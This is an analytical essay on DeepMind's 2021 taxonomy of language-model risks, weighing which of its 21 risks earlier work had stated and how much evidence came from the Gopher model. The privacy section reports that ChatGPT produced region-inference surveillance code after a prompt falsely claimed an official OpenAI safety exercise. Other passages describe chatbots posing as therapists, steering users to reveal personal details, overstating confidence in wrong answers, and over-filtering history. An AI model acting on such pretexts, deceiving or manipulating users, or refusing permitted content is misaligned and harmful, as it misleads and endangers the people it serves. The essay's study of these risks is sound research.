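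The centre was not independent of industry. It received funding from Google and Microsoft, though not directly for the report, according to a disclosure in the report's July 2022 revision. The acknowledgements include Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, a Google researcher who had worked on the Parrots paper, and Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, who co-wrote the taxonomy and had also commented on the Parrots paper. If Gabriel read the Stanford draft before its release, DeepMind's team may have known the report's arguments while they were still writing the taxonomy. DeepMind may also have influenced the report, since Gabriel helped to improve it. But Stanford organised and wrote the report, so it is better evidence than the Parrots paper that people outside a frontier lab could produce a broad analysis of these risks in 2021.

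## Which of the 21 risks were new

Other people had described most of the 21 risks before DeepMind published its list. A risk counts here as "already stated" if an earlier publication described the same harm arising through the same mechanism. A shared topic is not enough. For example, Bender and colleagues described how police arrested a Palestinian man over a mistranslated Facebook post. That case and the taxonomy's surveillance entry both involve the authorities reading what people write online, but a translation error caused the arrest, whereas the entry is about governments using a model to identify their critics correctly.

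Two sources sometimes describe the same risk under different topics. One entry in the taxonomy covers leading users to do something unethical or illegal, with an invented example of a chatbot that recommends "physical escalation" to a quarrelling husband. Bender and colleagues argued that readers who repeatedly see a stereotype may start to discriminate. In both cases, a reader acts on model output that endorses something harmful.

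### What OpenAI had already discussed

DeepMind wasn't the first lab to publish on such risks. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had a section on the model's broader impacts. On 14 October 2020, OpenAI researchers met colleagues from Stanford and other universities to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised the discussion the following February, and referred readers to the GPT-3 paper and the Parrots paper for fuller references. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, so the summary could not attribute remarks to individual participants. Two of the paper's four authors did this work while at OpenAI.

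The participants discussed disinformation, bias and job automation, all of which are in the taxonomy. They disagreed about whether producing disinformation with a model would be cheaper than paying people to write it. One doubted that the danger was great, because photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and had already made the public more alert. The participants agreed that somebody should study the costs. Weidinger and colleagues cite the workshop for the view that human writers might remain cheaper.

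Another participant noted that some models treat all words alike, while people care much more about a wrong age than a misplaced preposition. The taxonomy gives a similar explanation for misinformation, that training rewards a model for likely text whether or not it is true.

Participants also suggested that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. If so, a finding that depended on one lab's model would usually have come from another lab a little later. The workshop is therefore good evidence that raising these risks did not require DeepMind in particular, but weaker evidence that it did not require a frontier lab, since OpenAI took part.

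### The 21 risks compared

For some risks, the clearest earlier source is a work that Weidinger and colleagues cite:

- A 2019 UNESCO report criticised voice assistants that present themselves as female and put up with abuse.
- In the same year, researchers in Google's PAIR group warned that people who mistake an AI for a human may rely on it too much or tell it too much.
- In 2020, medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied, "I think you should".
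- In a 2021 paper on Codex, the model behind the coding tool Copilot, OpenAI researchers suggested that such tools could lower the cost of malware that changes itself to avoid detection.

In the table, "yes" means an earlier source had stated the entry's main harm and its mechanism. "Partly" means earlier sources had stated only some of it, or had described it for other kinds of software. The last column gives clear examples and is not a complete list.

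| Risk | Label in the taxonomy | Already stated? | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Yes | Bender and colleagues; Bommasani and colleagues |
| Exclusionary norms | Observed | Yes | Bender and colleagues |
| Toxic language | Observed | Yes | Bender and colleagues |
| Lower performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Yes | Bender and colleagues; Bommasani and colleagues |
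| Leaking private information | Observed | Yes | Bender and colleagues |
| Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Partly | Studies of social media posts, from 2013 |
| Leaking or inferring sensitive information | Anticipated | Partly | Bender and colleagues, on leaks |
| False or misleading information | Observed | Yes | Tamkin and colleagues; Bender and colleagues |
| Material harm from false information, e.g. in medicine | Observed | Yes | Test of a GPT-3 medical chatbot, 2020 |
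| Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | Observed | Yes | Bender and colleagues |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Yes | Tamkin and colleagues; Bommasani and colleagues |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Yes | Bommasani and colleagues |
| Code for cyber attacks, weapons or other malicious use | Anticipated | Yes | OpenAI's Codex paper, 2021, on malware |
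| Surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Partly | Reports on AI surveillance, 2019 and 2020 |
| Overreliance on systems that seem human | Anticipated | Yes | Google's PAIR group, 2019 |
| Exploiting users' trust | Anticipated | Yes | Google's PAIR group, 2019 |
| Stereotypes from an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Observed | Yes | UNESCO, 2019 |
| Environmental harm from running models | Observed | Yes | Bender and colleagues; Bommasani and colleagues |
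| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Yes | Bommasani and colleagues, on inequality |
| Undermining creative economies | Anticipated | Partly | Tamkin and colleagues, on creative writing as a job |
| Unequal access to benefits | Observed | Yes | Bender and colleagues |

The taxonomy labels 11 risks "observed" and 10 "anticipated". By the rule above, earlier sources had stated 17 of the 21, including all 11 observed risks. The other four, all anticipated, were partly new. It makes sense that earlier sources covered the observed risks, because a risk needed evidence to be labelled observed, and whoever published that evidence had usually described the harm as well.

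Bender and colleagues had stated nine of the 17 risks, although the taxonomy cites them on only four. For fraud and inequality, the table relies on the Stanford report, which came out when DeepMind's list was nearly finished. DeepMind's team may well have thought of these two risks independently, but the Stanford report would have made them public in August 2021 even if DeepMind had published nothing.

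### Inferring private facts

A model can reveal a secret that was never in its training data. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for recipes without soft cheese, and then whether she can still use the sauna. The chatbot may correctly guess that she is pregnant, because it has learned from other people's writing that such questions often go with pregnancy. The guess doesn't depend on her medical records, so removing them from the training data wouldn't prevent it.

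The idea of inferring personal information from what people write is older than large language models. By 2013 researchers were predicting age from online writing, and later studies used posts to predict political orientation and relapses into addiction. Security researchers call this attribute inference, and *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (2021) cites several earlier studies of it on social networks.

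Weidinger and colleagues applied the idea to language models and pointed out that a prompt can reveal as much as a tweet. They also explained why inferring a fact differs from leaking it, even though the person affected may not notice a difference. A model that leaks acts as a "storage device" for its training data, so its developer can remove private data or use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one record. Neither would protect the woman in the example, because the developer would have to stop the model from making that kind of guess.

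Nobody needed Gopher to think of this risk, since the studies of online posts were up to eight years old. A large model would have been more useful for measuring how often such guesses are right. Outsiders can now study the risk with a public chatbot. In a test reported in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT wrote working code for estimating which region a person comes from after a prompt presented the task as an official OpenAI safety exercise. The code used spellings such as "colour" or "color", regional slang and the names of local institutions.

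### Working out secrets

The entry on sensitive information covers security flaws, military plans and trade secrets, as well as true answers that harm the person who asks. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a severe diagnosis, which a chatbot might deliver to someone who is alone, without the support a doctor can offer.

Others had already described the part of this risk that comes from leaks. In December 2020 Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-2's training data included online discussions of computer code, and such discussions can describe unfixed security flaws. Bender and colleagues had given the example of searching a model for advice on avoiding taxes, and Weidinger and colleagues use the same example when they introduce information hazards.

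The part about inference is more original. Weidinger and colleagues suggest, citing no earlier source, that a model might combine many pieces of information to work out a secret it had never read. For instance, if someone asked which members of parliament would be most likely to accept a bribe, the model might infer the answer from voting records. The paper presents this as a future possibility, so they probably hadn't seen Gopher do it.

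### Surveillance and censorship

Sorting through a whole population's messages used to take a huge number of people. By 2019 and 2020, researchers and journalists were reporting that governments increasingly used AI for this work. Weidinger and colleagues connected these reports with a finding that GPT-3 could learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples. Instead of training a program on each new topic, which might take thousands of labelled posts, a censor could give a large language model a handful of posts that criticise a minister and ask it to find more like them.

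They also described how censorship can reinforce itself. People who expect the state to read their posts may stop writing what they think. If a government censors an online encyclopedia, models later trained on it will be affected too.

Social networks were already using language models to find hate speech. In their chapter on misuse, Bommasani and colleagues discussed this kind of detection mainly as a defence against harmful machine-written content, and worried about detectors flagging innocent posts. Weidinger and colleagues instead considered the risk that someone would misuse an accurate detector.

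The entry combines published facts in a new way. Gopher would have added little, because the results for GPT-3 and the use of such models on social networks were already public.

### Imitations of creative work

Copyright protects a song or story, but not the general idea behind it. Weidinger and colleagues imagined a model that writes something different enough from the original to be legal, but similar enough that people buy it instead. The artist would lose income and be unable to sue. They compared this to "patent-busting", in which a company develops a drug that works like a patented one but differs just enough to avoid the patent. They acknowledged that cheap substitutes can also benefit the public.

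Several parts of this argument had appeared earlier. Tamkin and colleagues reported that participants had named creative writing as one of the more enjoyable jobs involving text, and that this raised the question of which jobs models should automate. The Stanford report's legal chapter discussed whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which depends partly on whether the new use substitutes for the original. The taxonomy itself mentions that people had used OpenAI's models to write poems in the style of Robert Frost and Maya Angelou, and stories in the style of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett. It credits the stories to GPT-2, but the Reddit post it cites has GPT-3 in its title.

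This entry is the most likely to contain a new argument, because it describes a harm for which copyright law offers no remedy. A lawyer may have made the point earlier, though. Weidinger and colleagues didn't need Gopher to make it, since the argument is legal and their examples came from another company's models.

### The cost of running a model

The taxonomy focuses on the energy used to run models, a concern the Parrots paper had already raised. The Parrots paper gives energy figures only for training, but it suggests that companies might do better with a model that uses less energy to run, even if it takes more to train.

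Bommasani and colleagues then estimated that a slightly more efficient translation model, running at the scale of a commercial service, could save between 78 and 12,768 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, depending on the electricity supply. Saving the 284 tonnes that the Parrots paper reports for one training procedure would take about 22 days at the higher rate and about ten years at the lower. They also explained that a company can train a model wherever electricity is clean, but often can't run it there, because users expect quick answers.

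Weidinger and colleagues added the use of fresh water to cool data centres, and industry figures from a 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues. Amazon's cloud business had claimed that running models accounted for 90% of its machine-learning demand, and Nvidia had put the share of the total workload at 80 to 90%. Neither figure was a measurement of energy use, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that reliable data were lacking. A company with a popular product could have supplied data on large-scale use, but DeepMind could not have got them from Gopher, which had no outside users.

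### What the arrangement added

Since little of the content was new, the taxonomy's main contribution may be its structure. Weidinger and colleagues briefly stated the mechanism behind the harms in each of the six risk areas. For misinformation, the mechanism is that a model gives high probability to false or misleading text. Removing toxic text from the training data can reduce toxic output, but they explain that removing every falsehood would still leave a model that sometimes makes false statements. A model that has read only true sentences, including "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may still treat "Leila owns a cat" as quite likely because it resembles the others.

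Other mechanisms explain their risks less well. Weidinger and colleagues say that discrimination and toxicity arise because the model accurately reflects natural speech, including its prejudices. That explains stereotypes, but not their example of a model that can't answer a question in Czech, which is more likely to result from a shortage of Czech text. They say that automation, access and environmental harms arise because widely used applications benefit some groups more than others, which explains inequality but not energy use.

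The taxonomy also identifies six points of origin, which are places where risks can enter:

- the choice of training data
- the model's robustness, for example against revealing what it has memorised
- the way the model learns
- the computing cost
- the purposes people use it for
- who has access to applications built on it

The Stanford report had a similar scheme, with stages from the creation of data to the use of a finished product. Weidinger and colleagues added the caution that the origin of a risk isn't always the best place to deal with it. Private information enters through the training data, for example, but a developer who can't find all of it can still limit who uses the model and for what.

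They then listed seven kinds of remedy, from public policy to product design. A product designer can stop an assistant from presenting itself as a submissive woman, but misinformation also requires action from governments and civil society. This advice is fairly general. Weidinger and colleagues recommended mapping the possible remedies for each risk as a first step, but did not do this for their 21 risks. Tamkin and colleagues had been more specific about bias. They listed nine measures, including tests before release and training with human feedback, and reported that nobody at the workshop considered any of them a complete solution.

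The most practical part of the structure is the warning that fixing one harm can worsen another. It was not new where filters were concerned. Tamkin and colleagues had noted that content filters can work against marginalised people who have reclaimed a slur, and Bender and colleagues had made a similar point about lists of banned words. Weidinger and colleagues found conflicts of this kind in several risk areas:

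- A model could adjust what it treats as toxic to each user's identity, but this could create new problems with privacy and stereotyping.
- A model that refuses to complete "the Holocaust was", but will complete "the Cultural Revolution was", may avoid some hate speech at the cost of withholding history.
- If training becomes more efficient, companies may train larger models and use as much energy as before.

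### Does arranging known risks count as a contribution?

Sorting known risks into groups produces new knowledge if readers can learn something from the arrangement that they would miss by reading about each risk separately. The two privacy entries are an example. A developer who had only read about leaks might remove personal data from the training set and think that this had solved the privacy problem. The taxonomy lists the inference of private information next to leaks and explains why inference needs a different remedy.

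The objection is stronger for the last risk area, which combines energy use, jobs, creative work and unequal access. These have mostly different causes and remedies, so a developer learns almost nothing from the grouping.

An arrangement can also be useful by saving people work. Weidinger and colleagues suggested what to read for someone with one minute or ten, and gave separate advice to model builders and to newcomers. They illustrated 17 of the 21 risks with a short exchange between a user and a model, and invented all but one. The labels also help developers decide what to address first. A product team could check its plans against DeepMind's list much more easily than against the Parrots paper or the 200-page Stanford report.

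This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't show that the work needed a frontier lab. Sorting the risks took wide reading, people from several disciplines and most of a year, and Stanford could have provided all three. DeepMind's staff may have had an advantage in knowing which decisions come up when a company builds a model, and most of the six points of origin correspond to those decisions. But researchers at OpenAI had the same kind of experience.

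## How much of the evidence came from Gopher

A lab can add evidence about known risks even if it identifies few new ones, and in 2021 DeepMind had Gopher, a model that nobody outside the company could test. The taxonomy's appendix lists its evidence, so anyone can count how much came from Gopher.

The appendix has 21 rows, one per risk, and 69 citations, counting a source once for each row it appears in. Two of the 69 are to the Gopher paper, which is one of six sources on toxic language and one of nine on false or misleading information. (One of those nine is probably a mistake, because the row lists a paper on prompt design by Zhang and colleagues, while the main text relies on a different paper, by Zhao and colleagues.) Without Gopher, both risks would still have had enough evidence to count as observed.

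Weidinger and colleagues cite the Gopher paper twice in the main text. The first citation, in the introduction, is one of several for the statement that language models are growing quickly. The second supports the claim that even advanced models give detailed, correct information in some circumstances and wrong information in others. The entry on toxic language doesn't mention Gopher, so a reader has to open the Gopher paper to learn what DeepMind measured.

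Some of the evidence also came from an earlier study by DeepMind researchers. For stereotypes, the appendix lists a 2020 paper by Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, who found biases about countries, occupations and genders in models trained on news articles and Wikipedia. Huang later worked on both Gopher and the taxonomy. The models in his study were much smaller than Gopher, and many university groups could train similar ones.

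### The models behind the other evidence

Most of the remaining evidence on language models came from systems that other organisations had built, and researchers reached them in different ways.

Anyone could download the weights of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and T5. StereoSet, which tests for stereotypes about race, gender, religion and profession, found strong ones in the first four. HONEST, another test, found that GPT-2 and BERT completed sentences with hurtful stereotypes in six languages. Genta Winata and colleagues showed that GPT models and T5 performed worse in other languages than in English.

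Several of the best-known examples required only queries to GPT-3. Li Lucy and David Bamman had GPT-3 write stories and found that characters with female-sounding names appeared more often in stories about family and appearance. A college student used it to write a blog post that reached first place on the forum Hacker News, where few readers noticed that a program had written it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues asked it to match virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour, and it did only slightly better than chance.

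Some evidence did require help from a lab. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples they generated with GPT-2 were copied word for word from its training text, and some of those contained personal information. OpenAI had not published the training text, so they needed its help to confirm the copies. The warning about malware came from OpenAI's paper on Codex. Both cases support the view that a frontier lab can supply evidence nobody else has, but the lab was OpenAI rather than DeepMind.

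### Toxic text and model size

The Gopher paper contains much more evidence on these risks than the two rows suggest. DeepMind had trained all six models on the same data, so its researchers could examine the effect of size alone.

To measure toxicity, DeepMind's researchers took about 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of web text, and had each model continue every opening 25 times. They scored the results from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a program that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. They counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. They also had each model write 25,000 samples without an opening.

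Rae and colleagues reported that larger models responded to toxic openings with more toxic text, up to about 7 billion parameters, where the effect levelled off. Without an opening, toxicity was low and did not rise with size. But a second measure in the same paper complicates the first finding. It gives the chance that at least one of 25 samples is toxic:

| Model | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
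|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | 20% | 37% | 85% |
| 117 million | 20% | 41% | 88% |
| 417 million | 20% | 44% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 19% | 44% | 91% |
| 7.1 billion | 13% | 36% | 87% |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 15% | 38% | 89% |
| 1.4 billion, trained on C4 | 12% | 37% | 87% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 42% | 48% | 92% |

With toxic openings, the smallest model and Gopher differ by only four percentage points, and the middle sizes score highest. Part of the reason may be that this measure has little room to rise. Suppose each continuation independently has an 8% chance of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is then

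1 − 0.92²⁵ ≈ 0.88

If the chance per continuation doubles to 16%, the result only rises to about 0.99, so a large change in average toxicity can look small here. This doesn't explain the results for harmless openings, which had plenty of room to rise but showed no steady increase.

The last two rows of the table are more informative because they cover models trained on other data. The model DeepMind trained on C4, a filtered web dataset, produced toxic text less often than the same-sized model trained on Gopher's data. GPT-2, which was trained on pages linked from Reddit, produced it most often in every column. Rae and colleagues concluded that training data probably affects toxicity more than model size does, which supports Bender and colleagues' argument about data.

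Gopher's training text had an average toxicity score of 0.098, while text it generated without a prompt averaged 0.075. So the model did not amplify the toxicity of its data, at least when unprompted. An outsider who could query Gopher could have scored its output, but the comparison also required access to the training data.

### Recognising toxic text

A model that can write insults may also be useful for detecting them. Rae and colleagues showed each model up to 20 labelled comments, then asked whether a new comment was rude, hateful or aggressive, using 10,000 comments from a public dataset. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gopher reached about 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5, and the small models did about as well as guessing or worse.

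Gopher's errors also differed by group. It tended to classify harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, and toxic comments about atheists as harmless. This supports the taxonomy's warning about biased toxicity filters, but Weidinger and colleagues cite other studies for that point.

### Stereotypes and dialects

The researchers measured gender stereotypes by giving the models openings such as "The carpenter was a" and comparing the probabilities of male and female words. For each of 76 occupations they calculated

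B = log (total probability of female words ÷ total probability of male words)

A negative B means that the model associates the occupation with men. About two thirds of the occupations had negative scores, with "carpenter" and "sheriff" among the most extreme. "Dietitian" and "receptionist" were at the other end. The negative scores averaged −0.74. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about twice as probable as female words for these occupations.

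Stereotyping didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, and the measurement was sensitive to word choice. When Rae and colleagues changed "was" to "is", a slight downward trend with size disappeared. When they counted only "male" and "female", the measured bias was much smaller. These results are valuable because they show how easily a researcher could get a different answer from the same model. But the method was close to one OpenAI had used in its GPT-3 paper the year before, and anyone who could see a model's word probabilities could run it.

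A second test used sentences such as "The technician told the customer he had completed the repair", where the model had to work out who "he" was. Accuracy rose from 53% for the smallest model to 71% for Gopher. Accuracy remained considerably lower when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype about who does which job.

The results on dialect were clearer. All six models were worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in a style associated with white Americans. Predictions for both improved at about the same rate as model size increased, so the gap did not close. This result is directly relevant to the taxonomy's entry about lower performance for some groups, but the appendix doesn't list Gopher there.

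The same is true of the environment. Rae and colleagues calculated the emissions from training Gopher as

4,096 chips × 283 watts × 920 hours × 1.08 × 0.33 ≈ 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide

The 1.08 covers the data centre's overheads, such as cooling, and the 0.33 is the number of tonnes emitted per megawatt-hour. Only the developer would normally have all five numbers. The taxonomy leaves them out, probably because they concern training.

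Counting citations therefore understates what DeepMind knew. By the end of 2021 its staff had new measurements relevant to at least five of the 21 risks, but the appendix refers readers to those measurements for only two risks. Timing may explain some of this gap. Weidinger and colleagues say they completed the taxonomy in the summer, and the Gopher team was still working on its paper on 7 October 2021, the access date of two web pages in its bibliography.

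### Confident mistakes

To turn Gopher into a conversational agent, the researchers put a long instruction before the user's first message, describing Gopher's role and telling it to be respectful, polite and inclusive. With this instruction, the toxicity of replies to toxic questions no longer rose with model size. It tended to fall slightly, except for the most toxic questions.

In one conversation, Gopher gave sensible answers about bacteria and a correct Wikipedia link, but it wrongly classed all single-celled organisms as prokaryotes, when yeast, for example, is not one. In another, it named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open, answered that no country in South America speaks French, and gave 2 as the value of a famous expression that equals 0. When asked whether it had any doubts about its answers, it replied that it had none. Emma Raducanu won the tournament, but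 DeepMind had collected the training data in 2020, so the data could not include the result and Gopher should not have named a winner.

In the announcement, Rae and colleagues listed "the confident propagation of incorrect information" among the failures that persisted across model sizes. The conversations illustrate it well, but they're selected examples, and the paper gives no rate for such errors. Testers of GPT-3 had already published similar examples.

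A fact-checking test offers firmer evidence. The researchers gave the models short claims based on Wikipedia and asked whether each was true, false or impossible to judge from the available information. Using only what it had learned in training, Gopher was right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. It could separate true claims from false ones with 78% accuracy, and larger models did this better. But beyond about a billion parameters, larger models were no better at separating false claims from those that lacked evidence, so they had learned more facts without getting better at recognising when they lacked one.

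### Are larger models less truthful?

Gopher's results conflict with the taxonomy on one point. In their entry on false information, Weidinger and colleagues write that models such as GPT-3 assign high likelihoods to false claims, "with larger models performing less well". They cite the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions. Lin and colleagues reasoned that a larger model would imitate human writing better and so repeat more human errors. They found this pattern in GPT-3, GPT-2, T5 and GPT-J.

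Rae and colleagues ran the multiple-choice version on three of their models and found the opposite. They tried four set-ups, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original prompt | DeepMind's prompt | DeepMind's prompt, answers shown | Answers shown, plus ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 22.5 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| 7.1 billion | 25.3 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 27.3 | 25.3 | 29.5 | 43.7 |

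Random guessing would score 22.6%. For the first two columns, the researchers gave the model each possible answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. For the other two, they gave it all the answers in a lettered list, and it chose a letter.

The largest model is more accurate than the smallest in all four columns, but how convincing this is depends on the set-up. With 817 questions, chance can easily move a score by three points either way. Under the original prompt, Gopher scores two points higher than the 7.1-billion-parameter model, or about 16 questions, which could be luck. The gain is 6.5 points with the answers shown, which probably isn't luck, and more than 20 points with ten examples.

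Two differences could explain the disagreement with Lin and colleagues. Lin's team had chosen many of their questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so GPT-3 was bound to do badly. DeepMind got its best results by showing Gopher the possible answers, and choosing among them is easier than producing a true answer unaided. Gopher is unlikely to have copied answers from the benchmark, since DeepMind had assembled the training data about a year before the benchmark appeared. Rae and colleagues suggested that more representative training data might have helped, but said that tests on other large models would settle the matter.

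The sentence in the taxonomy accurately reports what Lin and colleagues found. But DeepMind had a result from its own model that qualified this finding, in a paper released the same day and listed in the same row of the appendix. Someone who read only the taxonomy would think all the evidence supported the same conclusion. The most likely reason for the omission is haste, since TruthfulQA appeared only three months before the two papers and both teams must have dealt with it late.

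Weidinger and colleagues make a safer, broader claim that larger models alone will not fully solve the problem of false statements. Even at its best, Gopher got more than half of the questions wrong. DeepMind had evidence on this risk that could have improved the taxonomy, but Weidinger and colleagues didn't use it.

### When reducing toxicity harms the people it should protect

DeepMind had original evidence for the taxonomy's warning about conflicting remedies, but it did not come from Gopher. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl and colleagues tested several ways of making a model less toxic, including removing toxic text from the training data and blocking toxic output. Five of the ten researchers also worked on the taxonomy.

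The methods worked well according to Perspective API, but the treated models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups or in their dialects. Toxicity filters often mistake such text for abuse, so a model trained on filtered data sees less of it. When Perspective API still gave high toxicity scores to text from a treated model, human readers frequently disagreed. Past a certain point, the methods were therefore lowering the score without preventing much actual abuse.

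Welbl and colleagues used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, about 200 times smaller than Gopher. Five months earlier, Albert Xu and colleagues at two American universities had published the same main finding in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They used GPT-2, whose weights were public, and found that after detoxification it produced worse text when the input was in African American English or mentioned a minority group. They traced this to the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers, in which harmless mentions of such groups often occur alongside abuse.

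Weidinger and colleagues cite both papers for the conflict. DeepMind's study strengthened the evidence by testing other methods on another model and adding human judgements, but the warning would have been in the literature without it.

### What citations cannot show

DeepMind's best argument for its own importance is about who develops the models more than about published results. Weidinger and colleagues mention that access to raw models is limited, and that a model can go from research to a product so quickly that outsiders have little time to find its faults. Often the same organisation trains the model and builds the product. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that developers bear much of the responsibility for dealing with the risks.

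A lab's access to its own models is a good reason for it to test them before anyone uses them, but a weaker reason to think that a general list of risks has to come from a lab, because the list covers language models as a class. DeepMind published the Gopher paper and the taxonomy on the same day, and the argument about access applies mainly to the Gopher paper.

Still, access to Gopher could have shaped the taxonomy without leaving a citation. Nearly half of the people who wrote it also worked on the Gopher paper, and Jack Rae, who led that paper, commented on drafts. People who had spent months watching a model mix correct biology with confident errors might have judged some risks more serious than people who had only read about them. They might also have added risks from their own experience, which the bibliography would not show.

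One argument in the entry on false information may be an example. Weidinger and colleagues suggest, without citing a source, that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will stop checking it. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question. If nobody checks the more accurate model's answers, 10 people act on an error. The less accurate model gives 500 wrong answers, but if its users catch 99% of them, only 5 people act on an error. The conclusion depends on how much less people check the more accurate model, and the taxonomy includes no data on that.

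Researchers who study autopilots and other automated systems had worried about this effect for decades, so although using Gopher could have brought it to mind, the argument didn't require a language model of any size. The four partly new risks didn't require Gopher either. Private experience with the model may have made the team quicker or more confident, but nothing in the taxonomy verifiably depends on it.

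### How long would the evidence have taken without Gopher?

Without Gopher, the taxonomy would have faced almost no delay. It would have lost two citations, and every risk would have kept the same label.

The measurements in the Gopher paper are another matter, because in December 2021 few outsiders could study a family of models that reached such a size. Three projects from the following year show how soon others could have produced comparable results:

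- In May 2022, five months after the Gopher paper, Meta announced OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, and researchers could apply for the largest. Meta's team ran its own tests for toxicity and stereotypes, and found that more toxic openings led to more toxic text.
- In July 2022, after seven months, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers called BigScience released BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. They had trained it on a French public supercomputer, and anyone who accepted the licence could download it.
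- In November 2022, after eleven months, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, known as HELM. They compared 30 models under the same conditions, with toxicity, bias and truthfulness among the things they measured.

Gopher probably made the evidence on toxicity and model size available about five months earlier, and a broad set of measurements on very large models up to eleven months earlier. Participants in OpenAI's 2020 workshop had suggested that reproducing a lab's results would take six to nine months, which falls within that range.

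The delay would have been shorter for some findings. In the same month as the Gopher paper, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, reported that an instruction to behave well stopped toxicity from rising with model size. Rae and colleagues cite this as evidence that the effect is reliable across models, but the finding would also have appeared in December 2021 without DeepMind. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had already published the weights and training text of GPT-J, so outsiders could compare a model's toxicity with that of its data, though only for a model with 6 billion parameters.

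One weakness of the estimate is that the teams behind the 2022 projects could read the Gopher paper, which may have influenced what they chose to measure. Another is that OPT-175B came from a company with a frontier lab's resources, so it shows only that the evidence did not have to come from DeepMind. BLOOM is a better example of work outside industry. HELM falls between the two because the Stanford team had to rely on companies for access to several of the 30 models it compared. None of the 30 was DeepMind's, so almost a year after Gopher was announced, the most thorough outside comparison still could not include it.

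These delays also count from the date of publication, but DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and kept the results to itself for a year. Its researchers could have known about the model's toxicity 17 months before Meta announced OPT-175B. DeepMind's lead was therefore much longer than the gap between publications, but for most of that time nobody outside the company benefited from it.

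### Access in 2026

In 2026, researchers can download a very large language model to study. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best models with public weights were on average about three months behind the best closed ones, judging by a combined score on many tests. If that estimate is right, researchers elsewhere should soon be able to study a risk that first appears in a closed model because of its general ability.

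However, an open model may match a closed one on a combined score and still lag far behind it on a particular skill. Models with similar scores can also have different faults. The results for C4 and GPT-2 suggest that two models of about the same size can differ greatly in toxicity because of their training data, which developers usually keep private, including many that publish their weights. Once a closed model is on sale, outsiders can measure how often it produces abuse, but they still need the developer's help to compare that rate with the training text, as DeepMind did for Gopher, or to test the model before release.

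## Harms from talking to a chatbot

Google's PAIR group and UNESCO had described all three of the taxonomy's human-computer interaction risks by 2019, before anyone had a system as fluent as GPT-3. Of the taxonomy's six risk areas, this one still looks most like DeepMind's own idea, because neither the Parrots paper nor the Stanford report treats harm to a chatbot's users as a category. DeepMind could also have added evidence of how people behave when they talk to a model like Gopher.

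### How each harm comes about

People are used to conversing only with each other, so they tend to treat a program that converses well as if it were a person. They may then assume that it has other human qualities, such as empathy, sound reasoning or a stable identity, and rely on it for things it can't do. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a user who feels anxious asks about therapy, and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist and begins a session. This can go wrong even when the user knows the chatbot isn't human, since people can still respond socially to a program. Users may also blame the chatbot for a bad answer when the company that built it is responsible.

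The second risk is that people reveal things in conversation that a company would otherwise struggle to find out. In the taxonomy's example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot says it depends on their mood and asks how they are feeling. A company could use such answers for surveillance or to make its product addictive. The chatbot could also steer the conversation towards topics that reveal more, or influence the user's thinking without their noticing.

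Weidinger and colleagues give two explanations for why people confide in chatbots. A chatbot may seem human enough to trust like a friend, or different enough from a human that the user doesn't fear being judged. Alison Darcy, who founded the mental health company Woebot, gave the second explanation for the appeal of talking to a machine. If both explanations are right, a designer can't reliably protect users' privacy just by making the chatbot less human-like.

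The third risk comes from the character a company gives its assistant. The taxonomy's example is an assistant called Jannine that answers a request for a dinner reservation with "your wish is my command". One such reply does little harm, but a product that millions of people use can reinforce the idea that women are there to take orders. A study of five South Korean voice assistants found that all of them had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. An assistant's name or way of speaking can also imply an ethnicity. These risks don't require a large language model, because a designer can write the assistant's lines by hand.

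### Evidence from websites and older chatbots

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that most chatbots and voice assistants of the time did not rely on language models. Their evidence for this risk area comes largely from those systems and even simpler ones.

For overreliance, the taxonomy cites an experiment by Kim and Sundar (2012), *Anthropomorphism of computers*. The researchers varied whether a health website had a human-like agent and how interactive the site was. They wanted to know whether people who treat computers as human do so mindfully, because they sincerely believe the computer deserves it, or mindlessly, without holding that belief. They found evidence that people do so mindlessly and reported that this had implications for how credible users found the site's information.

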